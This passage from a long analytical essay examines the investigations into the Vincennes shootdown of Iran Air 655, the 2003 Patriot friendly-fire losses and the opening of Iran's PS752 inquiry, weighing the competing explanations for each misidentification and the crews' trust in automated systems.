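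The F-14 label also made the radio warnings less useful for judging whether the aircraft was hostile. On the military distress frequency, operators addressed an "Iranian fighter" and later an "Iranian F-14", so an airline pilot would have had no reason to answer even if he had heard them. On the civil distress frequency, they called an unidentified aircraft and gave its course and speed. Fogarty judged that such warnings did not make clear which aircraft the ship meant, and thought the pilot probably was not listening to that frequency because he was busy climbing and talking to controllers. This airliner was therefore about as likely as an attacker to stay silent, but the captain treated its silence as a sign of hostility.

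At 0651 one officer noticed that the aircraft was rising slowly, jumped up and called "possible COMAIR" (a commercial aircraft) to Captain Rogers and the adviser. Rogers raised a hand in acknowledgement. Fogarty's report describes no further check, and the tag on the display still read "F-14". The investigators found no other challenge to the label.

### A climb reported as a descent

The ship had two independent measurements of altitude, and both showed the airliner climbing steadily. The ship's radar measured a climb to 13,500 feet, and the airliner's transponder reported 12,900 feet three seconds before impact.

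Fogarty concluded that the captain received correct ranges and altitudes until about 0653:45, when the aircraft was 15 miles away. The coordinator then began to report that it was descending. According to Crowe, the investigation concluded that the decision to fire came about 20 to 30 seconds after the first such report. Worried that the gunfight was distracting the senior officers, the coordinator spoke at every gap on the voice circuit and was shouting by the end. The adviser passed the reports on without looking at the readout directly in front of them, which would have shown the aircraft climbing. "Data to me doesn't mean anything," the adviser told the investigators, explaining that they had reacted to people they knew to be reliable.

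Three other crew members supported the coordinator, but Crowe noted that they might not have reached the same conclusion independently. One operator who remembered hearing about a drop of 5,000 to 6,000 feet sat at a console with no altitude readout.

To explain the coordinator's reports, Fogarty suggested that in the excitement the coordinator may have called out only the range, which listeners took for altitude, or may have confused the two numbers on the console. The figures fit this explanation well. As an aircraft approaches, its range falls from 11 to 10 to 9 miles, and a listener could hear those numbers as 11,000, 10,000 and 9,000 feet. Crist described the reported descent as 1,000 feet per mile, the rate this confusion would produce. The coordinator also remembered the aircraft being at 10,000 feet when it was 10 miles away, but its recorded altitude there was 12,950 feet.

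This does not explain why several other operators remembered 7,800 feet. Flight 655 was at that altitude only twice, once while climbing and again 33 seconds after the missile hit, as the wreckage fell. Fogarty used the fall to explain one operator's memory. The ship's message to headquarters that day also gave 7,800 feet and descending, with a speed of 445 knots and the Mode 3 code 6675 instead of 6760. At the formal hearings, which began ten days later, some witnesses gave the same wrong figures. They may have agreed because they had talked to one another in the meantime, so their agreement is poor evidence of what each had seen on a console.

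### The reused track number

Rogers proposed a different explanation, which Dotterway developed in a master's thesis with Rogers's cooperation. It begins with events that the ship's tapes confirm. The Vincennes first numbered the airliner 4474. The frigate USS Sides, on the same data link, reported the same aircraft as 4131. At 0648 the Vincennes's computer matched the two tracks, adopted 4131 and dropped 4474. According to Dotterway, the system did not alert operators to such changes. At 0651 the British destroyer HMS Manchester joined the link and transmitted the number 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft over the Gulf of Oman, more than 100 miles away.

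Rogers told Dotterway that when the airliner was near the 20-mile point, he asked what 4474 was doing. An operator typed in the number instead of selecting the symbol on the screen, and Rogers was told that the contact was descending from 12,000 feet at 459 knots. According to this account, the answer was accurate but described an American A-6 attack jet.

The tapes offer some support for this explanation. At 0652 an operator called up track 4474, the A-6, for five seconds. It was 110 miles away, flying at 448 knots at 11,900 feet. After the shootdown, the identification supervisor remembered a speed of 445 knots and another operator remembered 450, both much closer to the A-6's speed than to the airliner's.

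Fogarty's report rejects a data-link problem because number 4131 never referred to two aircraft at once. This is true, but Rogers described a different problem, in which the crew asked about an old number that now belonged to another aircraft.

A more serious objection is that the computer dropped track 4474 about 40 seconds after the operator called it up, so it was gone by about 0653:45, when the coordinator's reports of a descent began. A mix-up could explain why a few operators remembered a descent at around 20 miles, but it does not easily explain the reports in the last half minute before the captain fired. The mix-up explanation also conflicts with Fogarty's conclusion that the captain was getting correct altitudes until 15 miles, although that conclusion must rest partly on memory too. A single five-second reading cannot show that the A-6 was descending, so that detail depends on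 Rogers.

Dotterway also tested the idea statistically, using 18 altitudes that witnesses remembered. Those close to the recorded flight path rose over time, while those far from it fell, and Dotterway concluded that the crew had been watching two aircraft. This is weak evidence because the recorded path was a climb, so altitudes selected for being close to it will also rise. The altitudes far from it could just as well include misread ranges and memories of falling wreckage.

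Roberts, who supervised the thesis, reports that Rogers said the crew had briefed Fogarty's team on the track numbers. Roberts found no sign that Fogarty's report fully took this into account. Three years later Roberts and Dotterway (1995), in *The Vincennes incident*, still called the mix-up "one possible explanation". Cox's 2018 account presents it as fact. The tapes establish that the number was reused and that someone looked it up. No one has proved that this misled the captain, and Rogers told Dotterway that it was only one piece of the puzzle.

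### Testing "scenario fulfillment"

Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist why the crew's memories differed so much from the tapes. Based on their advice, the report suggests that the coordinator, convinced that the aircraft was an F-14, "appears to have distorted data flow" in an unconscious attempt to make the evidence fit, which it calls "scenario fulfillment". Psychologists who later testified to Congress also blamed stress and complex technology.

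The theory fits the direction of the error, since a crew expecting an attack would look for a descent. It fits the timing less well. The crew settled on an F-14 at about 0650, but operators continued to read the aircraft's altitude correctly for more than three minutes afterwards. One radio warning addressed an "Iranian fighter" at 7,000 feet and another gave 9,000 feet, and both figures matched the tapes. Expectation alone did not distort those readings, so if it caused the later error, something else must have changed in the last half minute, such as rising stress as the aircraft came within missile range.

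The tapes show signs of stress. The officer coordinating air defence pressed "engage" four times when the console required a choice of weapon, and found the right button only after the captain had turned the key. But this officer was inexperienced, so the mistakes may reflect a lack of training as much as stress.

Roberts quotes a medical team that considered it "highly implausible" that five or more trained people at separate displays would misperceive the data in the same way. Rogers reproduced the team's report in a 1992 book. Roberts treats this team as the one that advised Fogarty, but by Roberts's own account its visit ended on 7 August, after Fogarty had signed his own report. The team's objection would be strong if the five had formed their views separately, but one person was repeatedly announcing a descent over a shared circuit, so a single misreading could have produced most of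 the reports of a descent.

The adviser's behaviour fits the theory better. They admitted that the holiday-weekend warning, the F-14 deployment and the gunfight had influenced their judgment. They then accepted a report of descent that fitted what they already believed, without looking at the screen, but this does not require distorted perception. A misreading of the range is a simpler explanation for the coordinator's numbers, and expectation explains why nobody challenged them.

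### The same contact from USS Sides

The Sides was about 18 miles from the Vincennes and shared its data link. Commander David Carlson, captain of the Sides, also heard that the aircraft was an F-14. David Evans's 1993 case study for the U.S. Naval Institute includes Carlson's account of what happened next.

Carlson ordered the ship's missile-guidance radar onto the aircraft, a warning that usually made Iranian military pilots turn back, but the aircraft did not turn. Fogarty's report notes that airliners do not normally carry equipment to detect such a radar, so the lack of reaction was at least as consistent with an airliner as with a military aircraft. Carlson judged the aircraft to be no threat because it was climbing, slow and emitting no military radar signals, and because F-14s had no record of attacking ships. Rogers also noticed that it was emitting no radar signals. Crist reports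 that this was why Rogers held fire at 20 miles, but Rogers knew that an F-14 could attack with its radar off.

Cox writes that Carlson, the captain of the Sides, recognised the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but in his own account Carlson considered it harmless without rejecting the F-14 label. Two operators aboard the Sides judged that the transponder code belonged to the regular airline flight. They remembered telling the officer in charge of the ship's weapons, who did not remember hearing it.

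Carlson was astonished to hear that Rogers intended to fire, and went over the evidence again. He then reasoned that an Aegis cruiser with an intelligence team must have better information: "He must know something I don't know." He said nothing, and later accepted some responsibility for his silence. The Vincennes's advanced equipment made its identification more credible to Carlson, even though his own simpler equipment was giving the right answer.

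The example of the Sides shows that a crew could hear the aircraft called an F-14 and still correctly recognize that it was climbing. The comparison with the Vincennes is not entirely fair, because the Sides was not fighting gunboats and the aircraft was not heading straight for it.

### Would accurate reports have stopped the launch?

Fogarty's report calls Rogers's decision prudent given the information he had. It also states that he "might not have engaged" if he had relied only on the data from the ship's combat system. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal".

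Crowe, the chairman, disagreed and thought neither the Mode 2 code nor the reported descent was critical. He reasoned that an attacker could transmit a civil code or none at all, and that an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still descend and attack. He thought the captain's real problems were the gunfight, the shared airfield, the closing course, the unanswered warnings, the absence of identifying radar signals and the lack of time.

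Most of these factors would have applied to any airliner on that route that morning. The Vincennes had manoeuvred to within a mile of the centre of the air corridor, so a scheduled flight was bound to come almost straight at it. Rogers also thought it suspicious that the aircraft was off the centreline. It was little more than three miles off, in a corridor 20 miles wide, but the ship's large display showed the corridor as a single line.

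Crowe's argument also fits poorly with the report's opinion that altitude was among the most useful signs that an aircraft had no hostile intent. Rogers had already let the aircraft pass the 20-mile point at which the crew had said the ship would fire. A correct report of a steady climb might well have influenced a captain who was still looking for a reason to wait. Nobody can know, but Crist's judgment that the false report may have been decisive seems better supported than Crowe's that it was unlikely to have mattered.

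Fogarty recommended that the Navy find a way to make the interrogation gate follow the selected track, and that it consider showing altitude on the large display. Crowe wanted that display to show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. Crist had censured one officer, but the copy released by the U.S. Department of Defense shows that the Secretary of Defense ordered the censure withdrawn, as Crowe had recommended.

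### Later criticism of the official account

Much of the later criticism concerns how the Vincennes came to be in a gunfight. The ship had entered Iranian territorial waters, which the Navy left out of the version it first released. Crowe told reporters that the ship was in international waters and later admitted that this was wrong. In 1992 *Newsweek* and ABC's *Nightline* accused the Navy of covering up the actions of an overeager captain and a panicked crew.

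The order of events in the surface fight is also in dispute. In Fogarty's account, the boats were closing on the American ships when Rogers asked permission to fire at 0639. Less's staff gave permission at 0641. Evans points out that, according to Crowe's 1992 testimony to Congress, the boats did not turn towards the Vincennes until 0642. Evans also cites video from the ship's bridge showing the crew of one Iranian boat relaxing on deck as the cruiser passed. Carlson, Evans's main source and a severe critic of Rogers, thought there had been no need to fight the boats at all.

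This affects how reasonable it was to suspect an air attack, but not what the radar recorded. Crowe argued that Rogers had every right to link the approaching aircraft to an attack by the gunboats. If the Vincennes had pursued boats that were not attacking it, he had less reason to expect a fighter as part of a coordinated Iranian plan, though Iran might still have sent one to defend the boats.

Roberts cites reports that Fogarty's team also never interviewed commanders aboard the carrier Forrestal, where Roberts says the A-6 was based.

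## The investigations of the 2003 Patriot shootdowns

The Patriot crews who shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq read their screens correctly, but the screens labeled the aircraft as enemy missiles. This was nearly the opposite of the problem aboard the Vincennes, where the combat system had the right altitude and people reported the wrong one. A second look at the altitude readout might have saved Flight 655, but the Patriot crews would have seen the same wrong label if they had checked again.

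A Patriot battery has a radar, launchers and a truck-mounted control station where two soldiers watch screens. Its software labels each track and shows the label as a symbol. John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who has worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, describes its two operating modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode the battery fires only if an operator approves, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

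In 2003 the Patriot batteries were deployed to stop Iraq's short-range ballistic missiles. They had no assigned role against aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee of outside experts that advises the Pentagon. But they could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar transmissions.

| Aircraft | Label | What the crew could check | Time available | Result |
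|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAF Tornado, 22 March | Anti-radiation missile | Mode 4, which brought no reply; no Mode 1 codes and no direct link to headquarters | About one minute | Two dead |
| US Air Force F-16, 24 or 25 March | Hostile, exact category unclear | Probably nothing, as the crew had reportedly taken cover | Unknown | The pilot fired first and hit the Patriot's radar; no injuries |
| US Navy F/A-18C, 2 April | Ballistic missile | Other units' reports, and speed data on a separate tab | Seconds | One dead |

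### A descending Tornado

The Tornado, serial number ZG710, was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The pilot had just begun to descend when the missile hit the aircraft at 17,938 feet. It was 0248 on 23 March in Kuwait and still 22 March in London.

The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when the symbol for an anti-radiation missile appeared, heading straight for them. According to the Ministry of Defence, the software identified such missiles by their flight profile and other features, using criteria broad enough to cover the many types available worldwide. A fast aircraft descending towards a nearby runway could also meet those criteria. The British board of inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. Tighter criteria might miss an unfamiliar missile, but the board evidently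 accepted that risk.

One of the criteria for the label was the lack of an IFF reply. The crew interrogated the track, got no reply and fired. They may well have taken the lack of a reply as confirmation, but the label already depended on it, so the same evidence was counted twice.

A Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the label and the launch. The board found no firm evidence that the Tornado had answered any interrogation during the mission. A British missile unit that regularly checked the IFF of departing aircraft had not logged a fault. The navigator had checked the switches at the right times. There were procedures for returning with a failed transponder, but the crew could use them only if they knew it had failed. They too were relying on the absence of a signal, in their case a cockpit warning that did not cover every kind of power failure.

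The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States. The crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery, and the board thought this might explain why they had trouble getting the Mode 1 codes. The missing equipment may also have limited their view of the airspace. The board thought that with a wider view, the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft whose IFF had failed.

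An account on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, adds that the other Tornado's IFF was working. An aircraft that doesn't respond to IFF but is following a friendly one down the same route is much more likely to have a broken transponder than to be a missile. The British summary does not mention whether the Patriot crew had noticed the other Tornado.

There was also little reason to expect an anti-radiation missile. Aircraft usually carry these weapons, and no Iraqi aircraft flew during the war, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*. Philip Coyle, a former head of operational testing at the Pentagon, asked in that article why Patriots were shooting at aircraft. The crew believed they were shooting at a missile, so a fairer question is who they thought had launched it. But the war was only days old, and a battery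 with such poor links may not have known that no Iraqi aircraft were flying.

### One minute, three minutes or ten seconds

According to the board, the crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The Cove says, without giving a source, that three minutes passed between the Tornado being labelled a missile and its destruction. Hawley (2007) gives a figure of less than ten seconds in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of the Army's efforts to fit the system to its operators.

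These figures may measure different intervals. Three minutes would include the interrogation, the decision and the Patriot missile's flight. One minute may be how long the crew could still decide whether to fire. Hawley's ten seconds might be the last step before launch, but he gives it as an example of how little time crews have against ballistic missiles, and the software had not labelled the Tornado as a ballistic missile. The board's figure deserves the most weight because its members had witness statements from both countries and exchanged information with the US Army's investigators. If The Cove is also right, though, the label was on the screen for some time before anyone had to act on it.

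The board's view that a short delay would probably have changed the label depends on the flight path. The Tornado matched the criteria for an anti-radiation missile only as it began its descent. Such a missile keeps heading for the radar until it hits, whereas an aircraft going to a runway has to level off, slow down or turn, so a little more tracking should have distinguished the two. Repeating the IFF interrogation would not have helped, because a transponder without power cannot reply.

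The board itself wrote "probably", and its published summary gives no simulation or calculation to support the claim. The crew also had reasons not to wait, because their training taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. That training had focused on generic threats rather than on threats specific to Iraq or on recognising false alarms.

### A faulty transponder or eight factors

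The board named eight contributory factors. Five concerned the battery:

- the criteria for classifying anti-radiation missiles
- the rules of engagement for those missiles
- firing doctrine and crew training
- operation without direct links to headquarters
- IFF procedures, including the missing Mode 1 codes

The other three factors were the Tornado's faulty IFF, the planning of routes and airspace, and the orders and instructions given to aircrew. The Tornado had kept to the published speeds and heights, but planners had drawn up the procedure without considering where the Patriots were and which way they could fire. The board also found the instructions about flying without IFF misleading.

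US Central Command, which ran the war, published its own conclusion on 14 May 2004. It attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found no negligence by the Patriot crew, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The same day, British defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

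The British and American governments disagreed less about the facts than about which facts to call the cause. The British board also found that the Patriot crew had followed their rules of engagement and that a working transponder would have saved the aircraft. But narrower classification criteria would also have saved it, and a few more seconds of tracking might have. Each government had an interest in its own account, since the transponder was British and the battery American. The British list of causes is still more useful, because some transponders will always fail, and a battery that may shoot down any friendly aircraft whose transponder has failed needs another safeguard.

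The head of RAF Strike Command asked for a live IFF check with a ground station after every take-off, and for a cockpit warning that covered every type of IFF failure. Those changes would help future Tornado crews discover a fault, but they would not protect an aircraft from another service if its transponder failed over the same Patriot battery.

McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, an MIT thesis on the Tornado case, argues for examining how the parts of a system interact instead of looking for the part that failed. This approach suits the accident well, although a part probably did fail. The aircrew and the battery crew had both followed their procedures. The battery had both broad classification criteria, which are tolerable if crews can see the wider air picture, and poor communication links, which are manageable if the criteria are narrow.

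### The F-16 that fired first

There is much less evidence about the second incident, and it comes mostly from the press. The Los Angeles Times dates it to 24 March, while FlightGlobal and CBS News' *The Patriot Flawed?* give 25 March. A Patriot battery locked its radar onto a US Air Force F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired a radar-seeking missile and disabled the battery.

Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that the crew had left the Patriot on automatic so they could take cover, and that it then misidentified the F-16 as hostile. If so, nobody was at the controls to check the identification.

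The pilot made the opposite mistake and took an American radar for an Iraqi one. His inference was reasonable, because a friendly battery is not supposed to target friendly aircraft, and Coyle thought he did the right thing. But the only evidence that the radar was hostile resulted from a misidentification. Robert Riggs, a Dallas television reporter travelling with the battery, told CBS that he and the others on the ground all thought Iraqi mortars were attacking them.

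### A missile that was not there

On the night of 2 April, two Navy F/A-18 Hornets were near Karbala on their way back to the carrier Kitty Hawk. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes a summary of the investigation that Central Command later released. A Patriot battery identified Lieutenant Nathan White's Hornet as an Iraqi missile and told the battalion's command centre, which marked its path as a missile track. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, also detected a missile and decided that it was itself the target.

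According to the summary, the matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile". The command centre ordered two missiles to be launched, and they killed White. The summary did not explain why the operators mistook an aircraft for a much faster missile.

Three stations agreed, but their agreement may have been very weak evidence because they used the same kind of equipment and exchanged reports. In *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, the MIT physicist Theodore Postol suggests that two similar radars following the same target can create a false missile track between them. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) adds that a battery that picks up a neighbour's signals may calculate a target where none exists, and the system may then link this false target to a real aircraft nearby. With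 so many batteries close together, a second radar could help cause the error it seemed to confirm.

Postol, who worked outside the investigations, called this a guess. Hawley, who read the Army's inquiry reports, also attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference but does not say where the interference came from.

Hawley's account differs from Central Command's in two ways. He says there was nothing at the position of the missile track, rather than a mislabelled Hornet, and that the Hornet happened to be close by. He also says the Patriot missile's own seeker looked for a ballistic missile, failed to find one and locked onto the aircraft.

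Hawley also denies that the command centre meant to fire. After the loss of the Tornado, units began keeping their launchers on standby as a precaution, so that the batteries could stay in automatic mode without firing and commanders would get a second look at any target. On 2 April the officer in charge at the command centre ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired. Hawley thinks the officer either did not know this would happen or forgot it under pressure.

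*Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) gives a similar account of the order, based on unnamed Army sources. It also reports that none of the battalion's data recorders was working. The Vincennes investigators could compare memories with tapes, but the Patriot investigators had to rely far more on memory, and the conflict between the two versions may never be resolved. Hawley's explanation of the launch is more specific and has some support from Riggs's sources, though they may have been repeating the same story that reached the inquiry.

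Some evidence against the label was available. According to Riggs, operators could open a tab that showed whether a track was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the missiles launched before anyone had checked it. The crew had already seen many false tracks, but this one looked more convincing because several batteries were tracking it and the screen showed a launch point in Iraq and an impact point at their own position. Intelligence officers had also predicted heavy attacks with chemical warheads in that area. The symbol and the briefing supported the same wrong identification, as the Mode 2 code and the warnings about F-14s had done on the Vincennes.

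About 100 miles to the south, another battery was tracking the second Hornet when its symbol changed from unknown to ballistic missile. Riggs's sources say the battery's officers had orders to launch but waited to examine the flight data, and the aircraft survived. The officers were farther from the front and had more time. The next day, the screen of the battery that had shot down White showed 15 ballistic missiles at once, and the battery lost contact with the command centre. Its crew had the authority to fire but held back because they no longer trusted the symbols. That probably saved friendly aircraft, but a crew that has learned to ignore missile symbols may also ignore a real missile.

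An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer in the command centre for not stopping the missiles in flight. Hawley thought this recommendation relied on hindsight. Central Command announced in December 2004 that no disciplinary action was warranted.

### Why rare errors became likely

Between August 2003 and June 2004, the Defense Science Board reviewed Patriot's performance. It judged the defence against ballistic missiles a substantial success, because the batteries had engaged all nine missiles that threatened their assigned areas, destroying eight and probably the ninth. Any assessment of the two shootdowns should take that record into account.

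The board counted about 41,000 coalition flights and 60 Patriot units. If every unit had observed every flight, there would have been 2.46 million encounters between a unit and a friendly aircraft. If the chance of a wrongful launch was one in a million at each encounter, the expected number of wrongful launches would be about 2.5, and the chance of at least one would be 91%.

Each battery encountered only the flights within its range. With a tenth as many encounters, the chance of at least one wrongful launch falls to about 22%, which is still high for such a reliable system. The calculation also wrongly treats encounters as independent. If an aircraft's transponder has failed, it cannot reply to any of the batteries the aircraft passes, and a software weakness is present in every battery that runs the software.

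Testing could hardly have shown that the error rate was so low. To be 95% confident that the rate was below one in a million, testers would have needed about three million encounters without an error.

Hawley also reports that two of the 11 engagements by US Patriot units, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft. Both this figure and the two losses in 41,000 flights are accurate. The losses per flight measure a pilot's risk of being shot down, but an operator about to fire needs to know the share of engagements that are against friendly aircraft. That share was much higher because friendly flights outnumbered the engaged missiles by more than 4,000 to one.

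The Defense Science Board thought the way Patriot operated was poorly suited to these conditions. The system was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That would make sense under a heavy missile attack, when people cannot keep up, but in this war there were few missiles and many friendly aircraft. The board recommended giving operators more control and changing the software, displays and training to make that possible.

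It also found that Mode 4 had "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed the problem. An Army briefing described by Government Executive gives one reason. In earlier tests, so many units had interrogated the same aircraft that they overloaded the aircraft's transponders. Each additional battery therefore made friendly aircraft more likely not to reply, which made a missing reply weaker evidence that an aircraft was hostile.

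### What exercises had already shown

The Army had plenty of warning that Patriot might fire on friendly aircraft. CBS News cites a 1996 Pentagon report that the system had shown "very high 'fratricide' levels" in tests in the early 1990s. The military also confirmed to CBS that Patriot had problems with simulated friendly fire in exercises in 1997, 2000 and 2002. In one case, it would have destroyed a formation of four F-16s if its missiles had been real. The US Joint Forces Command similarly confirmed to the arms-control journalist Wade Boese that Patriot had targeted friendly aircraft twice in a March 2000 evaluation and again in April 2002 (*Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*).

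These reports do not give the labels the software had assigned, so they cannot show that anyone knew the software might mistake a descending aircraft for an anti-radiation missile. Hawley comes closer to showing this when he writes that a series of operational tests had revealed errors in how Patriot classified tracks, but that the information did not reach training or operating procedures. Crews continued to believe that the system would not confuse aircraft with missiles.

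The false ballistic-missile tracks were also known. An Army report quoted by Riggs says a battery in Jordan had encountered them before the invasion, and that nobody told the units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. Riggs also saw the problem in Kuwait. Soldiers in a command post were watching an apparent missile when an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst in and shouted at them not to shoot. The soldiers said afterwards that they had almost shot down a Navy F-18.

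This history weakens the argument from large numbers. An error that turns up repeatedly in a handful of exercises is probably much more common than one in a million. If so, the large number of flights explains why such an error was almost bound to happen in the war, but the Army could have discovered it from the exercises.

A false alarm can also pass for a success. On 18 January 1991, during the first Gulf War, Patriots in Saudi Arabia reacted to false targets, and one battery received credit for the first interception of a Scud. Most reports did not correct the error until after the war, according to GulfLINK's *False Alarms and False Targets*, a US Defense Department history. The same thing happened on a smaller scale in 2003. Riggs writes that the screens showed the ballistic missile as destroyed, and the crews were euphoric until they learned that they had shot down the Hornet. When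 a system counts such errors as successes, its users have little chance to learn how often it is wrong.

### Crews who trusted the system

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked the Army Research Laboratory for help. He was worried about "absolute trust in automation" among Patriot crews and described their work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team spent that summer and autumn reading the inquiry reports, interviewing people who knew the system and observing training.

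The team traced the shootdowns to decisions made years earlier. Patriot had inherited the logic of its automatic mode from Safeguard, a system built to stop nuclear warheads at the edge of space, where there were few friendly aircraft to hit. Patriot operated in much more crowded air, and the Army's original guidance was not to use the automatic mode. But ballistic missiles left too little time for any other mode, and after apparent success against Iraqi Scuds in 1991, the Army came to rely on it. Operators now supervised a computer instead of running the engagement themselves, but their training stayed the same.

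Hawley summarises the resulting culture as "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". The British board described the crews' training in almost the same words, but the two descriptions are probably not independent because the investigations had shared information. The Army's board criticised the training for teaching rote drills instead of judgement, and considered Patriot too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions.

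Hawley calls the crews' behaviour automation bias. The label fits what they had learned to do, but case studies cannot show that excessive trust caused the launches. In the Tornado case, even a sceptical crew would have had few other sources to consult and only a minute to consult them. The case for automation bias is stronger for the Hornet, because the speed data was available and the battery that took time to examine it held fire. Later sections describe laboratory evidence on whether people neglect such checks when a machine gives an answer.

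Hawley includes the Vincennes among the earlier accidents from which Patriot's developers should have learned. Both crews had difficulty supervising a complex system in a hurry, but they needed different remedies. Training the air-warfare adviser on the Vincennes to rely on the instruments would have helped, but the same training would have made the Patriot crews perform worse. They needed evidence that the system's classification did not already include, such as the planned routes of friendly aircraft or a view from another kind of radar.

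Hawley had warned about the automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper. Hawley says one of the Army's investigators later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. He himself claims only that specialists can predict the kinds of error that will occur, and admits that they are poor at predicting when or how often.

### Whether the reforms lasted

After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, barred the batteries from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Patriots launched no more missiles during the war. Iraq launched no more ballistic missiles at them either, which Hawley considers lucky because such missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to get permission to fire. Similar restrictions were still in place in 2017.

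The Army later replaced the practice of keeping launchers on standby with a feature called Weapon Safe. Hawley explains in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) that Weapon Safe has the same effect without the drawbacks, because an operator must explicitly agree to each engagement. That requirement would have prevented the accidental launch he describes on 2 April, but it might not have saved the Tornado, because the Patriot crew chose to fire at it.

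A new version of the software was meant to correct many of the faults seen in the war. When the Army tested it with soldiers in 2006, shootdowns of simulated friendly aircraft and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent", Hawley writes. Data links failed, and the system lost tracks or matched them wrongly. Hawley's team found that the test crews had completed their training events without reaching the required standard, so the results cannot show how much of the trouble came from the software. The team also came under heavy pressure to support releasing the software on the promise of later fixes.

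Training had improved in some ways by 2017. It included incidents like those of 2003, and instructors taught crews how to question a label. Hawley thought the most important change was that the Army now accepted that the system could be wrong. But courses were not much longer, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became experts. His team had demonstrated a new method in which crews practised difficult cases with expert instructors. Units got the extra equipment for it, but the Army did little to adopt the method.

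Hawley had also become less confident in more effective human control, the remedy that his team's 2004 recommendations and the Defense Science Board's had both called for. In 2017 he wrote that people are very poor at supervising automated systems, and that in many respects it is unreasonable to expect them to do it reliably. He still supported automation against large missile attacks, which would overwhelm people. Operational tests continued to produce errors like those of 2003, especially when events departed from the script and crews faced situations they had not trained for.

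## The investigations of Flight PS752

Shortly after six in the morning on 8 January 2020, a missile unit of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752 as it climbed away from Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. The Patriot crews of 2003 had trusted a wrong label from their software. In Iran's account of PS752, a person chose the label instead, relying on a display that showed every aircraft in the wrong direction because nobody had set the radar's north properly.

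Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, the country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation. Iran therefore investigated a shootdown by its own armed forces. The Civil Aviation Organization of Iran's *PS752 Accident Investigation* (2020), a factual report from that July, put the direction error at 107 degrees. The final report, published in March 2021, put it at 105 degrees.

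### From alert to launch

During the night, Iran had fired ballistic missiles at US bases in Iraq in retaliation for the US killing of General Qasem Soleimani five days earlier. Iranian forces expected the United States to strike back, but the authorities left most of the country's airspace open to airliners.

At about 4:00 Tehran time, the military told civil air-traffic controllers that a flight could start its engines only once the air-defence network had detected and cleared it, so that missile units would not mistake airliners for attackers. Under this procedure, the Air Defence Coordination Center received PS752's request to start engines and approved it about 20 minutes before the missile unit detected the aircraft. Staff at the Center therefore knew about the flight, but the operator who fired apparently did not connect it with the contact on the screen.

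The unit was a Tor-M1 (SA-15 to NATO), a tracked vehicle with its own radar and short-range missiles. In the table, times given to the second come from the factual report, whose investigators allowed for errors of up to three seconds. Information on the unit's earlier movements comes from a Revolutionary Guard general's public statement and Iran's final report, as cited in the Forensic Team's *Operator Action #1*, part of a 2021 Canadian government analysis.

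| Tehran time | Event |
|---|---|
| About midnight | The unit arrives west of Tehran |
| 4:54 | The unit moves 100 metres, and the direction error begins |
| 6:07 | The unit switches from standby to operation |
| 6:12 | PS752 takes off |
| 6:13:56 | The operator detects the airliner |
| 6:14:21 | The operator reports a target, but the message does not get through |
| 6:14:41 | The operator fires the first missile |
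| 6:14:59 | The first missile's fuse activates near the aircraft |
| 6:15:11 | The operator fires the second missile |
| 6:18:23 | The aircraft crashes |

The operator fired 45 seconds after detecting the aircraft and 20 seconds after trying to report it. Like the Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado, the unit had no working link to its headquarters when it fired. The Patriot crew's rules let them fire in self-defence, but according to the Iranian investigators, the Tor operator's rules prohibited firing without contacting headquarters and receiving an order.

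The first missile also made the airliner harder to identify. Until then, air-traffic receivers were getting proper signals from its transponder and from ADS-B, a system by which an aircraft broadcasts its position. Both signals stopped when the missile's fuse activated, leaving air-traffic radar with only an echo to follow. The Tor's radar was still tracking the target, and the operator saw it continuing on its path and fired again, 12 seconds after the first missile's fuse had activated. The target's continued path was little evidence of a threat, because a damaged airliner could have stayed on it for 12 seconds just as an undamaged attacker could.

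### How the error turned the picture

A radar antenna measures the direction of an echo relative to the vehicle that carries it. To convert this into a compass bearing, the system needs the vehicle's heading. If the heading is set wrong by 107 degrees, every bearing on the display is off by the same amount.

Bearings run clockwise from north, so east is 90 degrees, south 180 and west 270. When the operator detected PS752, it was at a true bearing of 143 degrees from the unit, to the southeast, where the airport lay. It was flying a course of 309 degrees, roughly northwest. The error changed these figures as follows:

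displayed bearing = 143 + 107 = 250 degrees

displayed course = 309 + 107 = 416, which is the same direction as 56 degrees
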